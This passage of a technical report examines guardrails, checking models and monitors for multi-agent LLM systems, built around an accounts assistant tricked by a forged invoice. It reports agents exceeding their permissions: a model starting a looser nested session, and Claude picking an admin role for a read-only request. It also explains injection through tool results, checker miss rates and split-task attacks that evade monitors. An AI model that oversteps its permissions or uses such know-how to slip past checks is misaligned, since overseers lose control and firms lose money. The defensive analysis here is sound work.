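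Even when the orchestrator consulted all four subagents and one recommended something dangerous, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. Another language model graded the runs, and it agreed with human experts on whether the risky subagent had kept control in 92.7% of a sample of 96. That agreement is high enough to support the general pattern but not small differences between systems.

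Mao and colleagues tried three defences with one orchestrator, MiniMax-M3:

- Hiding the subagents' identities improved 20 of 24 measurements, but the harm left at the end rose slightly in OpenCode and Pi.
- Proving that the identities were genuine increased the final harm in all three programs.
- Requiring a check before any change helped on most measures in OpenCode and Pi, but made most of them worse in OpenClaw, where few safer answers reached the orchestrator.

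The second result is less surprising given that proof that a subagent is a well-known model doesn't show what it has read or been told to do, and may make bad advice more persuasive. The defences also increased the average task time in OpenCode, from 153 seconds to 270 with hidden identities and 341 with the extra check.

Deployers can avoid much of this by specifying in ordinary code which subagent may make payments, because another subagent then can't get that permission by having a familiar name.

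### Better ways to delegate

The most direct remedy is to give the inner model the original request and its purpose. In Ding and colleagues' test with 43 tasks, including the user's own words prevented many of the failures that occurred with the subtasks alone. Ordinary code should copy those words into each call that can take an action, because an orchestrator may lose an important detail when it paraphrases.

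Some systems already pass on more than the task itself. The orchestration rules in *MS-Eval* (2026), a test of delegation in office work, require every subagent's instructions to be self-contained. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a project that turns mathematics into computer-checked proofs, the orchestrator can attach background notes, including a list of statements already known to be false. For the accounts assistant, the equivalent would be a list of account numbers the firm has paid before.

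Giving a subagent more context can expose private information. The employee's message may mention salaries or other customers, and the subagent may run on another company's model. Longer inputs also take more time and money, which Ruan and colleagues weigh against performance in AOrchestra. And if the transfer subagent receives the full invoice, anything the forger wrote in it reaches the model that can move money.

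A short, fixed form avoids most of these problems. The software could require every payment call to include the employee's request, the reason for the payment, whether the account is new and who confirmed it. Li and Wang recommend structured handoffs like this but did not test them. Whether the account is new should come from the firm's records, because a model filling in the form could leave it out or misstate it.

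Delegating in larger units gives the orchestrator a better view of what it is asking for, but a subagent with a whole job needs more permissions, uses more context and can make more mistakes before anyone checks its work. Using fewer subagents can also make the work less thorough. In a controlled test of 1,200 runs, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents required to use subagents read more of the material, and reported more of the details planted in it, than agents that had to work alone.

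The firm could therefore let many subagents read invoices in parallel but keep each payment as a single task. The rules in *MS-Eval* also favor resuming a subagent that already has the background, which saves resending it. This would be convenient for payments, but a subagent that has read a malicious invoice would carry the invoice's instructions into the transfer. A safer compromise may be to make the orchestrator write out the complete plan before it delegates the first step. If Ding and colleagues are right about why larger subtasks helped, this should provide much of the benefit without giving any subagent more access.

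Subagents need to give reasons when they refuse. If the transfer subagent returns "I can't confirm that this account belongs to the supplier", a person can check who owns it. Asking subagents to report their difficulties may not be enough, since *Lost in Delegation* found that such instructions brought limited gains. The software should treat a refusal differently from an ordinary failure, attach the instruction that caused it and pause any related work. However, a detailed reason can help a badly behaved outer layer find wording that the subagent will accept, which makes a limit on retries more important.

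Pausing early is important. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator had heard from all four subagents and changed course before the first action, compared with 56.5% when it changed course afterwards. Once a dangerous action was complete, the system undid the harm in only 3.9% of cases.

The simplest remedy for mistaken reports from a subagent is to include the source. In a simulated test by Wang and Mannby, five orchestrating models were wrong at least 94% of the time when they relied on a misled subagent's conclusion, and never wrong in 780 trials when they also had the original record. In a smaller test with a real agent program, requiring the subagent to quote the record reduced errors from 15 in 40 to 3, and warning that the records might be unreliable reduced them to 1. The warning uses far fewer resources, but it might also make a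 model doubt genuine records.

A firm can reserve the full form, the source documents and the telephone check for payments to new accounts, so these remedies needn't slow down every model call. Using the figures from the Bayes example, 990 of every 1,000 genuine payments would go through without delay, and the other ten would wait until someone had phoned the supplier.

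## Which guardrails run on inner calls, and how well checking models judge them

A firm can hold a payment until someone has phoned the supplier, but this works only if its software detects that the account is new. Software documentation largely shows which guardrails run on the payment call, but measuring how well they detect problems requires experiments.

A deployer can attach a guardrail to a position in the workflow (such as the first agent to receive a request), to a particular tool, or to every call that reaches a model. Deployers can easily assume that a check on one of these also covers another.

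### Checks in OpenAI's Agents SDK

The Agents SDK is OpenAI's code library for building applications out of several agents. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, its automatic checks cover only parts of a workflow:

- An input check runs only for the first agent in the chain.
- An output check runs only for the agent that produces the final output.
- A tool check runs only on the function that carries it.

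Suppose the firm gives the transfer subagent an input check that rejects payments to new accounts. If the orchestrator receives the employee's request and then hands the work to the subagent, that check never runs. A colleague reviewing the subagent's definition would still see the check and might reasonably assume it worked.

OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes the library's two ways of involving a second agent by who writes the reply. In a handoff, control moves to the specialist, which answers the user itself. When an orchestrator calls the specialist as a tool, the orchestrator keeps control and uses the result in its own answer. After a handoff to the transfer subagent, the orchestrator's output check doesn't apply, because the orchestrator no longer writes the final reply. If the orchestrator calls the subagent as a tool, that check covers the reply to the employee.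 In both cases, any output check runs after the money has been transferred.

Delegation itself has little automatic protection. A copy of OpenAI's documentation for its Python library, also titled *Guardrails*, explains that tool checks don't apply to the handoff call and that the library has no direct option for adding one to an agent called as a tool. A deployer can instead write an ordinary function that starts the subagent, which *Tools*, from the same documentation, suggests for more complicated orchestration. Ordinary functions can carry tool checks, so the firm could then inspect the orchestrator's task message before the transfer subagent receives it.

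It is less obvious whether an agent called as a tool runs its own input check, because it is the first agent in its nested run but not in the whole workflow. A deployer can test this by giving the agent an input check that rejects everything and seeing whether the agent still answers.

The table shows what would run if the orchestrator called both subagents as tools and the firm had written its own functions to open invoices and make payments.

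| Check | Request arrives | Subagent opens the invoice | Subagent pays through the firm's function | Subagent pays in a browser | Employee gets a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input check on the orchestrator | Runs | No | No | No | No |
| Tool check on the invoice function | No | Runs | No | No | No |
| Tool check on the payment function | No | No | Runs | No | No |
| Approval for the payment function | No | No | Pauses the payment | No | No |
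| Approval to start the transfer subagent | No | No | Pauses before the subagent starts | Pauses before the subagent starts | No |
| Output check on the orchestrator | No | No | No | No | Runs |

The browser column is the weakest because tool checks apply only to functions that the deployer writes. The TypeScript version of OpenAI's *Guardrails* excludes from these checks the tools that OpenAI hosts and the library's built-in tools for operating a computer, running commands and editing files. Approval to start the transfer subagent does cover the browser, but the approver sees the orchestrator's instructions, not the bank's payment page.

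Approvals reach further into a nested system than the automatic checks do. When an agent tries to use a tool that needs approval, the library pauses the run and returns the pending request to the application, along with a saved state. The application approves or rejects the request and resumes the same run, hours later if necessary. This works even if the agent is nested inside another or took over after a handoff. However, the application's code decides what counts as approval, and OpenAI's sample program approves every request in a loop. The sample is meant only to show the mechanism, but if a deployer copied it, runs would pause without anyone reviewing the requests. Approval is also unavailable for commands that run on OpenAI's servers through its hosted shell.

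An input check can run and still finish too late. By default, it starts alongside the agent to save time. If the check takes three seconds and the agent uses a tool after two, the tool has already run by the time the check flags a problem. OpenAI provides a setting that makes the agent wait for the check, which seems well worth the delay for an assistant that can move money.

A check can also run at the right moment but enforce the wrong rule. OpenAI's TypeScript guide includes a sample check meant to block requests for help with maths homework, but the code blocks a request when the checking model reports that it is *not* homework. The check would therefore let homework through and stop everything else. The condition is correct in OpenAI's other guide. This mistake is easy to make, but testing the check with one request it should block and one it should allow would catch it.

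In general, OpenAI advises putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. For security work, it recommends showing a separate reviewer the exact proposed action with only the context needed to evaluate it, and blocking the action if the review times out. Both measures would suit the accounts assistant's payment function.

### Permissions and hooks in Claude Code

Claude Code applies most of its protections to the whole session, so they cover subagents by default. If a developer bans a command in the settings file, the ban applies to the main conversation and its subagents. When a background subagent needs permission, Claude Code shows the request in the main session and names the subagent that made it.

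Inheritance can also loosen a restriction. A developer can give a subagent its own permission mode, such as one that asks before sensitive actions. But if the main conversation is in a mode that accepts file edits automatically or bypasses permission requests, Claude Code applies that mode to the subagent instead. A strict setting in the transfer subagent's file would therefore protect the firm only while the main conversation was in neither of these looser modes. Permission can also spread from a background subagent to the main conversation, if a person answers the subagent's request with a grant for the rest of the session.

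For firmer control, developers can write hooks, scripts that Claude Code runs at set moments, such as just before it uses a tool. The hook receives the proposed action and can block it. In Anthropic's example, a hook lets a subagent read a database but blocks any command that would change it. Hooks resemble the tool checks in OpenAI's library, but also work on built-in tools such as the command line.

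Hooks in the settings file apply inside subagents. A developer can also put a hook in a subagent's own definition, where it is easier to find but more likely to fail:

- If the developer hasn't marked the folder containing the definition as trusted, the subagent runs and Claude Code skips its hooks, leaving only an error in the debug log. Trusting a parent folder isn't enough.
- If the subagent came from a plugin, Claude Code ignores the hooks in its definition.
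- If the developer forgets to make the script executable on macOS or Linux, the hook fails and blocks nothing.

Anthropic has a good reason for the first two, since a hook is a program and a stranger's project could use one to run harmful code. The same precaution also disables hooks meant to prevent harm. A rule as important as the firm's telephone check belongs in the settings file, and the firm should test it by asking the subagent to break it.

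### Guardrails on every model call

Cloud services can attach a guardrail to the model call itself. On Amazon Bedrock, which hosts models from several companies, an administrator can write an access rule that rejects any model call without a specified guardrail, so neither an orchestrator nor a programmer can leave it out. Microsoft's Azure lets a deployer choose when a control runs, including when an agent calls a tool and when the tool returns its result. These tool checks work only on tools that support them, including browser automation, which the tool checks in OpenAI's library don't cover.

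A requirement like this is the best protection against forgotten checks, but it covers only calls made through the organisation's own account, not those an outside company makes inside its own tools.

Running a guardrail on every call also doesn't give it more information for judging each one. A filter on the transfer subagent's call would run every time and still let the forged payment through, so the failure would be in detection rather than coverage.

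### What a checking model is shown

A guardrail that has to interpret language is often another language model. This checker is also an inner model, so it can judge only what the surrounding software passes to it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one of these checkers in unusual detail. Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission requests with an automatic review. In the version described, the checker ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a long prompt that explained how to interpret an action, which kinds of action to block and what counts as the user's consent.

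Claude Code lets agents read files and edit files inside the project without consulting the checker, because reading changes nothing and developers can review and undo edits. The checker judges all other actions, including commands, web requests, changes outside the project and the creation of subagents. When a developer switches auto mode on, Claude Code suspends any broad permissions the developer granted earlier, such as permission to run any command, because they would let the most dangerous actions skip the checker.

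For each action, the checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes everything else the agent wrote, so the agent can't persuade the checker to make a bad decision. It also removes tool results, where an attacker's text usually gets in. A separate probe scans those results for hidden instructions before the agent reads them and adds a warning if it finds any.

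The checker works in two stages:

1. It answers with a single word, to block or allow, and is told to block if in doubt.
2. If the first answer was to block, it considers the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides.

Most actions pass the first stage, so the compute-intensive reasoning is rarely needed. A blocked agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks a person. If no person is available, it ends the session.

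When Anthropic showed the checker the agent's messages and tool results as well as its tool calls, the checker did worse on a test of agents exceeding their instructions, perhaps because the agent's account influenced its judgement. The checker missed the fewest cases when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things the user had plainly requested.

Leaving out the tool results would seriously limit the check on the accounts assistant, which takes the account number from the invoice. The checker would receive the employee's request to pay and a transfer to some account, but nothing showing where the number came from. Anthropic accepts this limitation to protect against malicious text. Including the forged invoice would help little, because it doesn't show that the firm has never paid this account.

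Anthropic later strengthened the checker by giving it facts of that kind. Before a command that could discard a programmer's unsaved changes, ordinary software now reports to the checker whether there are any. Before the agent publishes code, the software reports whether the destination is public or private. The agent doesn't supply these facts, so it can't slant them. A firm could provide its payment history the same way.

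### Checks at delegation and return

Subagents are a problem for a checker that relies on the user's messages, because a subagent receives its instructions from the orchestrator instead. If an orchestrator decided by itself to delete a database and delegated the job, the deletion would look authorised to a checker that monitored only the subagent.

Anthropic therefore runs the checker when the orchestrator delegates, while the user's real messages are still available for comparison, and the checker can block the delegation. It runs again when the subagent finishes, because a harmless subagent may have read something malicious while working. This second check covers the subagent's whole history of actions, but if it flags a problem, Claude Code only adds a warning to the report the orchestrator receives.

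The first check is more valuable for payments because the second runs only after the transfer is complete, when a warning can at most prompt someone to call the bank. Even the first check would have trouble catching the forged invoice, because the employee did ask for a payment to this supplier and the orchestrator passed the request on accurately.

### How often the checker is wrong

A checker can let a dangerous action through (a miss) or stop a harmless one (a false block). Anthropic measured both for the first version of auto mode:

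| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks in 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses in 52 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses in 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false blocks, but it also reverses some correct ones. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

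Even 0.4% is noticeable over a long task. If false blocks occurred independently, an agent taking 200 actions would meet at least one more than half the time:

1 − (1 − 0.004)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

Most blocks would also be mistaken if dangerous actions were rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the checker stops 83% of those. In a million actions, it would correctly block 830 and wrongly block about 4,000, so only about one block in six would be justified. That is tolerable when a block makes an agent retry once, but much less so when it interrupts a person.

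In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had permitted. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the checker took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says the checker finds "approval-shaped evidence" and doesn't check whether it covers the full consequences of the action. Anthropic tried changing the prompt to fix this but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The employee's message to the accounts assistant raises the same problem, since "please pay the attached invoice" approves the payment but not sending it to a new bank account.

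The checker does better when the request and the action plainly differ. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only billing access, Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and auto mode caught the mismatch.

By August 2026, Anthropic had also compared auto mode with human testers. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research company recruited 1,053 paid testers to work on coding tasks. In each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. They rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

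This is strong evidence that tired people approve almost anything, but weaker evidence about careful reviewers, because the testers were using an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. That suggests the firm should ask its employee to approve the whole payment, with the new account clearly marked, rather than each click separately.

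Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also looked for weaknesses in the checker by inserting artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the checker, and Apollo kept others back to test the result. Across both groups, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks Apollo kept back, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

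In a study commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs measured how much a checker adds to an agent's own resistance to hidden instructions. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access to the computer, and 5.83% when OpenAI's automatic reviewer checked its actions, so the reviewer stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Attacks on recent Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average without a checker and never with auto mode, so the test gives little information about how good Anthropic's checker is. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

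Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an independent test in which auto mode did much worse, missing 81% of the risky actions across 128 scenarios involving software infrastructure. Many risky changes never reached the checker because the agent made them by editing project files, so the 81% appears to include actions that were never checked as well as actions the checker misjudged. The scenarios were also ambiguous by design, whereas the commands in Anthropic's study of testers were clearly dangerous. A miss rate of 7% or 81% therefore means little without a description of the cases, and a deployer needs a rate measured on its own cases.

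The checker's financial cost is modest. Its first stage produces a single token, and its second reuses nearly all of the first stage's input, which providers process more cheaply the second time. Anthropic has stopped charging subscribers for the extra tokens.

### Judges that misread the ranking

A checking model for a nested system often has to decide whether a response obeyed the higher-ranking instruction. Such models also supply the scores in prompt-rewriting loops.

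Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, tested how well models judge whether other models followed instructions. They collected 842 sets of instructions and 6,011 responses, and people marked which requirements each response met. The researchers used these marks to work out which responses were better, then compared the judges' rankings with the correct order. A score of 1 means the judge's ranking matches the correct order, 0 means the two are unrelated, and −1 means the ranking is exactly reversed.

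Fifty of the instruction sets came from an earlier collection in which the system prompt and the user often disagree. For example, the system prompt might require three bullet points while the user asks for something else. On these fifty sets, 14 of the 16 judges scored below zero. They tended to prefer responses that pleased the user but broke the system prompt's rule.

The table shows how four of the judges scored on all the tasks with system prompts, both with and without a checklist of the requirements, and then on the 50 sets with frequent conflicts.

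| Judge | With a checklist | Without a checklist | Frequent conflicts, without a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.523 | 0.410 | 0.211 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.555 | 0.489 | 0.161 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.415 | 0.208 | −0.474 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.409 | 0.189 | −0.568 |

If there were no ties, a score of −0.568 would mean that the judge put only about one pair of responses in five in the right order, whereas random guessing would get half right. A system that acted on the judge's preferences would therefore usually reward the wrong behaviour.

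The conflicts were about things like format and length, so they don't show that the same judges would approve a payment that broke the firm's rule. A judge might be more likely to notice a dangerous action than a missing bullet point. The judges are also older than the best current models. Still, their mistake resembles the one in auto mode, where the checker gave too much weight to something the user had said.

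The checklist helped all four judges, probably because the people who prepared it had already decided which requirements counted. For the accounts assistant, asking "Did this payment follow the instructions?" leaves the judge to work out how the instructions rank. It would be safer to ask "Is this account new, and if so, does the telephone log show a call?"

Judges were also better at recognizing when a response met a requirement than when it didn't. With a checklist, the best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.909 out of 1 on met requirements and 0.681 on unmet ones. People showed the same pattern, scoring 0.923 and 0.744. Guardrails need to catch violations, so a judge's overall accuracy can overstate how suitable it is as a guardrail.

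### Why two checks are not twice as safe

If one checker misses 10% of dangerous actions, a deployer may hope that two will miss only 1%. That holds if their mistakes are independent. When both checkers have a miss rate of p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss the same action is

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

A correlation of 0 means that a miss by one says nothing about the other, and a correlation of 1 means that they always miss the same actions. For two checkers that each miss 10%:

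| Correlation | Actions that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second checker removes fewer than half of the first one's misses. It also adds false blocks. If either checker can stop an action and each wrongly stops 0.4%, together they wrongly stop up to 0.8%.

Repeated judgments from the same model are easy to collect, but they have a lot in common. Wen and colleagues had GLM-4.6 judge each response several times and took the majority verdict. With a checklist, its average ranking score rose from 0.422 with one vote to 0.484 with five, then stopped improving. Qwen-3-32B barely improved. Voting removes a model's random mistakes but not the ones it makes every time.

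Anthropic's experiment with testers shows the same problem between a model and people. Auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers rejected only 6 of those. If their mistakes had been independent, about 100 commands would have gotten past both. The actual number was 110, which gives a correlation of about 0.09. The correlation is small, but it makes the testers less useful as a second check on auto mode. They rejected 5% of the dangerous commands it let through, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

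Checkers can make the same mistakes because a case is hard for anyone, because they see the same incomplete text, or because they were built in similar ways. A checker built on the same model as the agent it guards can share that agent's weaknesses. Missing information has the strongest effect, because adding more models does not supply it.

A second check is therefore most useful when it draws on different evidence. For the accounts assistant, a few lines of code inside the payment function could compare the account number with the supplier's past payments. The code can't interpret an invoice or detect a strange request, but the forgery's wording can't affect the comparison. A model could then check what code handles badly, such as whether the orchestrator's instructions still match what the employee asked for.

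To measure the benefit of a second check before adding it, a deployer can run both checks on the same known bad payments and count how many of the first check's misses the second one catches. The second check's overall success rate is a poor substitute for this count. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, but adding them to auto mode would have reduced its misses only from 116 to 110.

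## Monitoring the whole tree of calls inside an application

A check on account numbers works because the firm keeps a list of the accounts it has paid. Other evidence about a payment is also in the firm's software, but spread across separate calls. The deployer can connect those calls by recording the call tree, so that a check can trace the payment back to the request that started it.

### What to record for each call

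The record of a call should include which call started it, who or what wrote its system instructions, the text of those instructions or a fingerprint of it, the tools and permissions the call had, and the result. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a text. Changing a single character changes the code, so the firm can confirm that a subagent received the approved instructions without storing another copy each time. The fingerprint can't show what changed, so the firm still needs to keep the full text of every version.

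The author is the hardest item to record, because the instructions often come from several places. The firm's code might combine a fixed rule, a task written by the orchestrator and a sentence copied from the employee. The code should label each part as it assembles them, since a model asked where its own text came from could easily get it wrong. The labels become less exact once a model rewrites something. If the orchestrator paraphrases a line from an invoice, the code can record only that the orchestrator wrote the sentence after reading material from outside the firm. That record would still help a reviewer decide which payments to check more closely.

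The record should show the permissions a call actually had rather than those its definition file requested, because the two can differ. In Claude Code, for example, a misspelt restriction leaves the subagent with every tool it inherited.

### What OpenTelemetry already defines

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. It records each operation as a span and links related spans into a trace, which is close to a call tree. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the fields for language models, and they cover roughly half of what the firm needs.

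| What the deployer needs | Does OpenTelemetry define it? | What the deployer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| The call that started this one | Yes, as the parent of any span | Code that links each subagent to its caller |
| The agent, its version and the model | Yes | Nothing |
| Text of the system instructions | Yes, but off by default | A decision to switch it on |
| Fingerprint of the instructions | No | The fingerprint and the approved one it should match |
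| Author of the instructions | No | A label for each part of the text |
| Tools offered to the model | Yes, but off by default | A decision to switch it on |
| Permissions granted | No | The permissions the call really had |
| Actions and their results | Yes, but the details are off by default | A decision to switch them on |
| Approvals | No | Who approved, when, and what they saw |
| Guardrail verdicts | Partly, in fields meant for grading responses | A list of the guardrails that should have run |

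The last row lets the firm separate coverage failures from detection failures after something goes wrong. There is also a field for a prompt's name, but it can't replace a fingerprint, because someone can edit a prompt without changing its name.

The conventions have these gaps because they are mainly meant to help programmers find faults. TinyFish, an AI company, points out in its newsletter that an auditor wants to know who authorised an agent and under what constraints, but the conventions identify only the software that ran.

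Setting the parent field correctly takes some work. In Drupal, a system for building websites, subagents' spans are not yet true children of the caller's span. According to Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, linking them properly is probably the right long-term fix, but it would disrupt existing dashboards, so the developers have postponed it. A parent link also shows only that one call ran inside another. To tell whether the orchestrator meant to delegate a payment, a reviewer also needs the task message.

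The conventions are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release by August 21. A deployer can use them now but will probably have to rename fields later.

Which program writes the record also matters, because an agent with access to the log files could change them, and a fault in the agent's own software could leave a gap. Kube Agentic Networking's *Observability in Agentic Networking* proposes recording traces in Kubernetes (software that runs applications across many machines) at gateways and similar points that the traffic passes through. A gateway can record every model call that uses it, but the application would still have to identify the instructions' author.

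### Five checks before money moves

With a call tree, the firm's software can run five checks, starting before a subagent begins work and ending just before the payment.

Before each call, code computes the fingerprint of the fixed part of the system instructions and compares it with the fingerprint of an approved version. If the rule about telephoning suppliers has disappeared, the fingerprints don't match and the code blocks the call. This check has to run after every program that edits the text, or it would miss later edits.

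**Limit permissions to the intersection.** A subagent should have only the permissions that both it and its parent hold:

P(call) = P(parent) ∩ P(subagent)

If the software applies this at every level, permissions can't grow further down the tree. The reading subagent can't make payments, so no subagent it creates can either, even if its definition file allows them. In Claude Code, a subagent's permissions can become looser, because a looser mode in the main conversation replaces the subagent's stricter one.

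OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model the company was using internally needed a command-line tool and, to reach it, started a nested coding session with looser permissions than the job required. An intersection rule would have blocked those permissions if it also covered sessions that a model starts from the command line.

Taken literally, the rule would let the transfer subagent make payments only if the orchestrator could make them too, and the firm has good reason not to give that power to a model that reads reports about strangers' invoices. The firm can instead keep two lists for the orchestrator, one of actions it may take itself and one of actions it may delegate, and limit the subagent to those of its own permissions that are also on the second list. Spending limits also need a running total, as with the travel budget under the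 Model Spec's scope rule.

Code can copy the employee's words into the transfer subagent's call, and it can also keep a copy that no model can reword. *Orchestral AI* (Roman and Roman, 2026) describes a library for building agents in which a tool can hold values that the model neither sees nor fills in. The payment function could hold the employee's request this way and check the payee and amount against it.

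**Review the sequence.** A monitoring model reads the calls so far, in order, and judges what they add up to.

Immediately before an irreversible action, ordinary code should either apply a fixed rule that no model can waive or wait for a person's approval. Roman and Roman's library can run several checks before a tool runs, such as blocking known dangerous commands, asking the user or consulting another model, and it stops the action at the first rejection. For the accounts assistant, the payment function would look up the account number and, if it is new, stop until a person has logged a call to the supplier. The caller must take the phone number from the firm's records, because a forger can print a different one on the invoice.

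The firm also has to close the route through the browser. It could remove the transfer subagent's bank login, leaving the payment function as the only way to pay, or have the bank require a second person's approval for new payees.

Each check catches a different fault in the accounts assistant:

| Fault | Check that catches it | Why it could otherwise get through |
|---|---|---|
| The outer layer drops the telephone rule | Comparison with the approved version | The subagent can't follow a rule it didn't receive |
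| Hidden text in an invoice leads the reading subagent to start a payment | Limit on permissions | The subagent may obey the text |
| The orchestrator orders $9,000 when the employee asked for $900 | Original request | The order looks complete by itself |
| The orchestrator splits a large payment to stay under an approval limit | Review of the sequence | Every payment is within the limit |
| The invoice is forged and the account is new | Fixed check | Every instruction is accurate |

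The forged invoice passes the first four checks because the instructions are the approved ones, the subagent is allowed to make payments, the employee did ask to pay this supplier, and the sequence looks like any other payment. A firm that can build only one check should therefore start with the fifth. That check fails if someone has already put the forger's account into the supplier's record, so changes to the record need a separate telephone check.

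### Rules in code and rules in a prompt

The firm could state the same rule in the transfer subagent's prompt, but the protection would be much weaker. In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain the difference using the task of fetching eight web pages, summarising each one and writing a report. A model managing this task chooses each step as it goes and may fetch one page twice, miss another or stop early, whereas a loop in ordinary code runs exactly eight times.

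The researchers trace this to how language models work. A model samples its output from a range of possibilities, including the output that decides what to do next, so a written rule only makes the right step more likely. Small failure rates add up over a long task. If a model followed a rule 99% of the time and each step were independent, it would get through 50 steps without a lapse only about 61% of the time:

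0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

A better model slows this decline but doesn't stop it. Adding more rules to the prompt may not help, because the rules compete for the model's attention. Qi and colleagues say that by the fifth step, a model given 20 or more rules follows some and has stopped following others.

They propose that a program control the order of the work and call the model only where the task needs judgement. If a check must run before a payment, the program runs it, and the model cannot skip it. Each call receives the full context of the calls above it but only a summary of finished work elsewhere in the tree. The surrounding software keeps the complete tree for replay and debugging. In the accounts assistant, the transfer subagent would automatically receive the employee's request, but it would probably receive the invoice summarised in a single line.

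Qi and colleagues report that their design, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 86.8% of tasks in 15 steps on OSWorld, a test of computer use. The public leaderboard listed 72.1% for the same model with up to 100 steps, and 80.4% for the best of the systems they compared. This suggests that moving control into code needn't make an agent less capable. However, the leaderboard systems differ from theirs in other ways, and the scores don't measure whether an agent obeys safety rules.

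Code guarantees that a check runs, but not that its result is right. If the payment function uses a model to judge whether an account looks genuine, that judgement can still be wrong. Code also enforces a mistaken rule as reliably as a correct one. The sample homework check, for example, blocked everything except homework. Qi and colleagues limit their claim to work with a known structure and accept that open-ended research may go better with a model in charge. Paying an invoice has a well-known structure, so the firm loses little by writing it as a program.

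### Monitors that read the growing record

Code can't easily recognise every harmful sequence, so the fourth check needs a model. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Yueh-Han Chen, Nitish Joshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitors that read a user's requests as they accumulate and look for a harmful goal that no single request reveals. The researchers also built a dataset of such requests and found that mixing in unrelated harmless requests made the goal harder to recognise.

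*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) extended that dataset. The researchers started with 583 harmless tasks and 582 harmful ones, each harmful task split into three to 13 requests. Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, wrote the agent's replies and simulated the results of its tools. The researchers also built 2,828 records in which the danger came from an instruction hidden in a tool result. In about a third of those, the agent ignored the instruction and finished the user's task, so the right response from a monitor was to do nothing.

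The researchers tested several kinds of monitor, each scoring the record from 1 to 10 as it grew. The table shows results with Gemma 4 as the monitor and false alarms on at most 10% of harmless records. "On time" means the monitor's first alarm came between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the action that completed the goal.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Split tasks caught | On time | Hidden instructions caught | On time |
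|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| The whole record, for the intent behind it | 95.6% | 16.6% | No usable setting | – |
| The whole record, for the agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Quotations that a separate call picks from the record | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

Reading the whole record cut the share of missed split tasks from about 22% to 5%. What the monitor was asked to judge also mattered. When it judged intent, its false alarm rate never fell below 63% on records with hidden instructions, probably because the same malicious text appears whether or not the agent obeys it. A monitor therefore has to look at what the agent did. For the accounts assistant, "Is this payment justified by everything before it?" should be a better question than "Does anything here look suspicious?"

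Most of the badly timed alarms on split tasks came early. In a sample of 21 early alarms, only one record contained nothing harmful up to that point, and many of the others concerned preparatory steps. Pramod and colleagues count early alarms as mistakes because they interrupt an agent before it has committed to anything harmful, though a firm might be happy to stop a suspicious payment too soon. The timing figures for split tasks are somewhat inflated, since the on-time share fell by about 12 percentage points on average when the researchers chose the alarm threshold on separate data.

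The monitors also had trouble recognising refusals. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still raised an alarm in 28–48% of cases where the agent refused at the first harmful step. A deployer should record a subagent's refusal, since it may be the only sign of a bad instruction, but the software needn't treat the refusal itself as an attack.

A 10% false-alarm rate would be much too high if each alarm stopped work automatically. If one task in 1,000 were harmful, then among 100,000 tasks the monitor that judged actions would catch 94 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 9,990 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be genuine. The same rate is easier to tolerate if an alarm only prompts a phone call, since a firm that makes 50 payments a week would make about five unnecessary calls.

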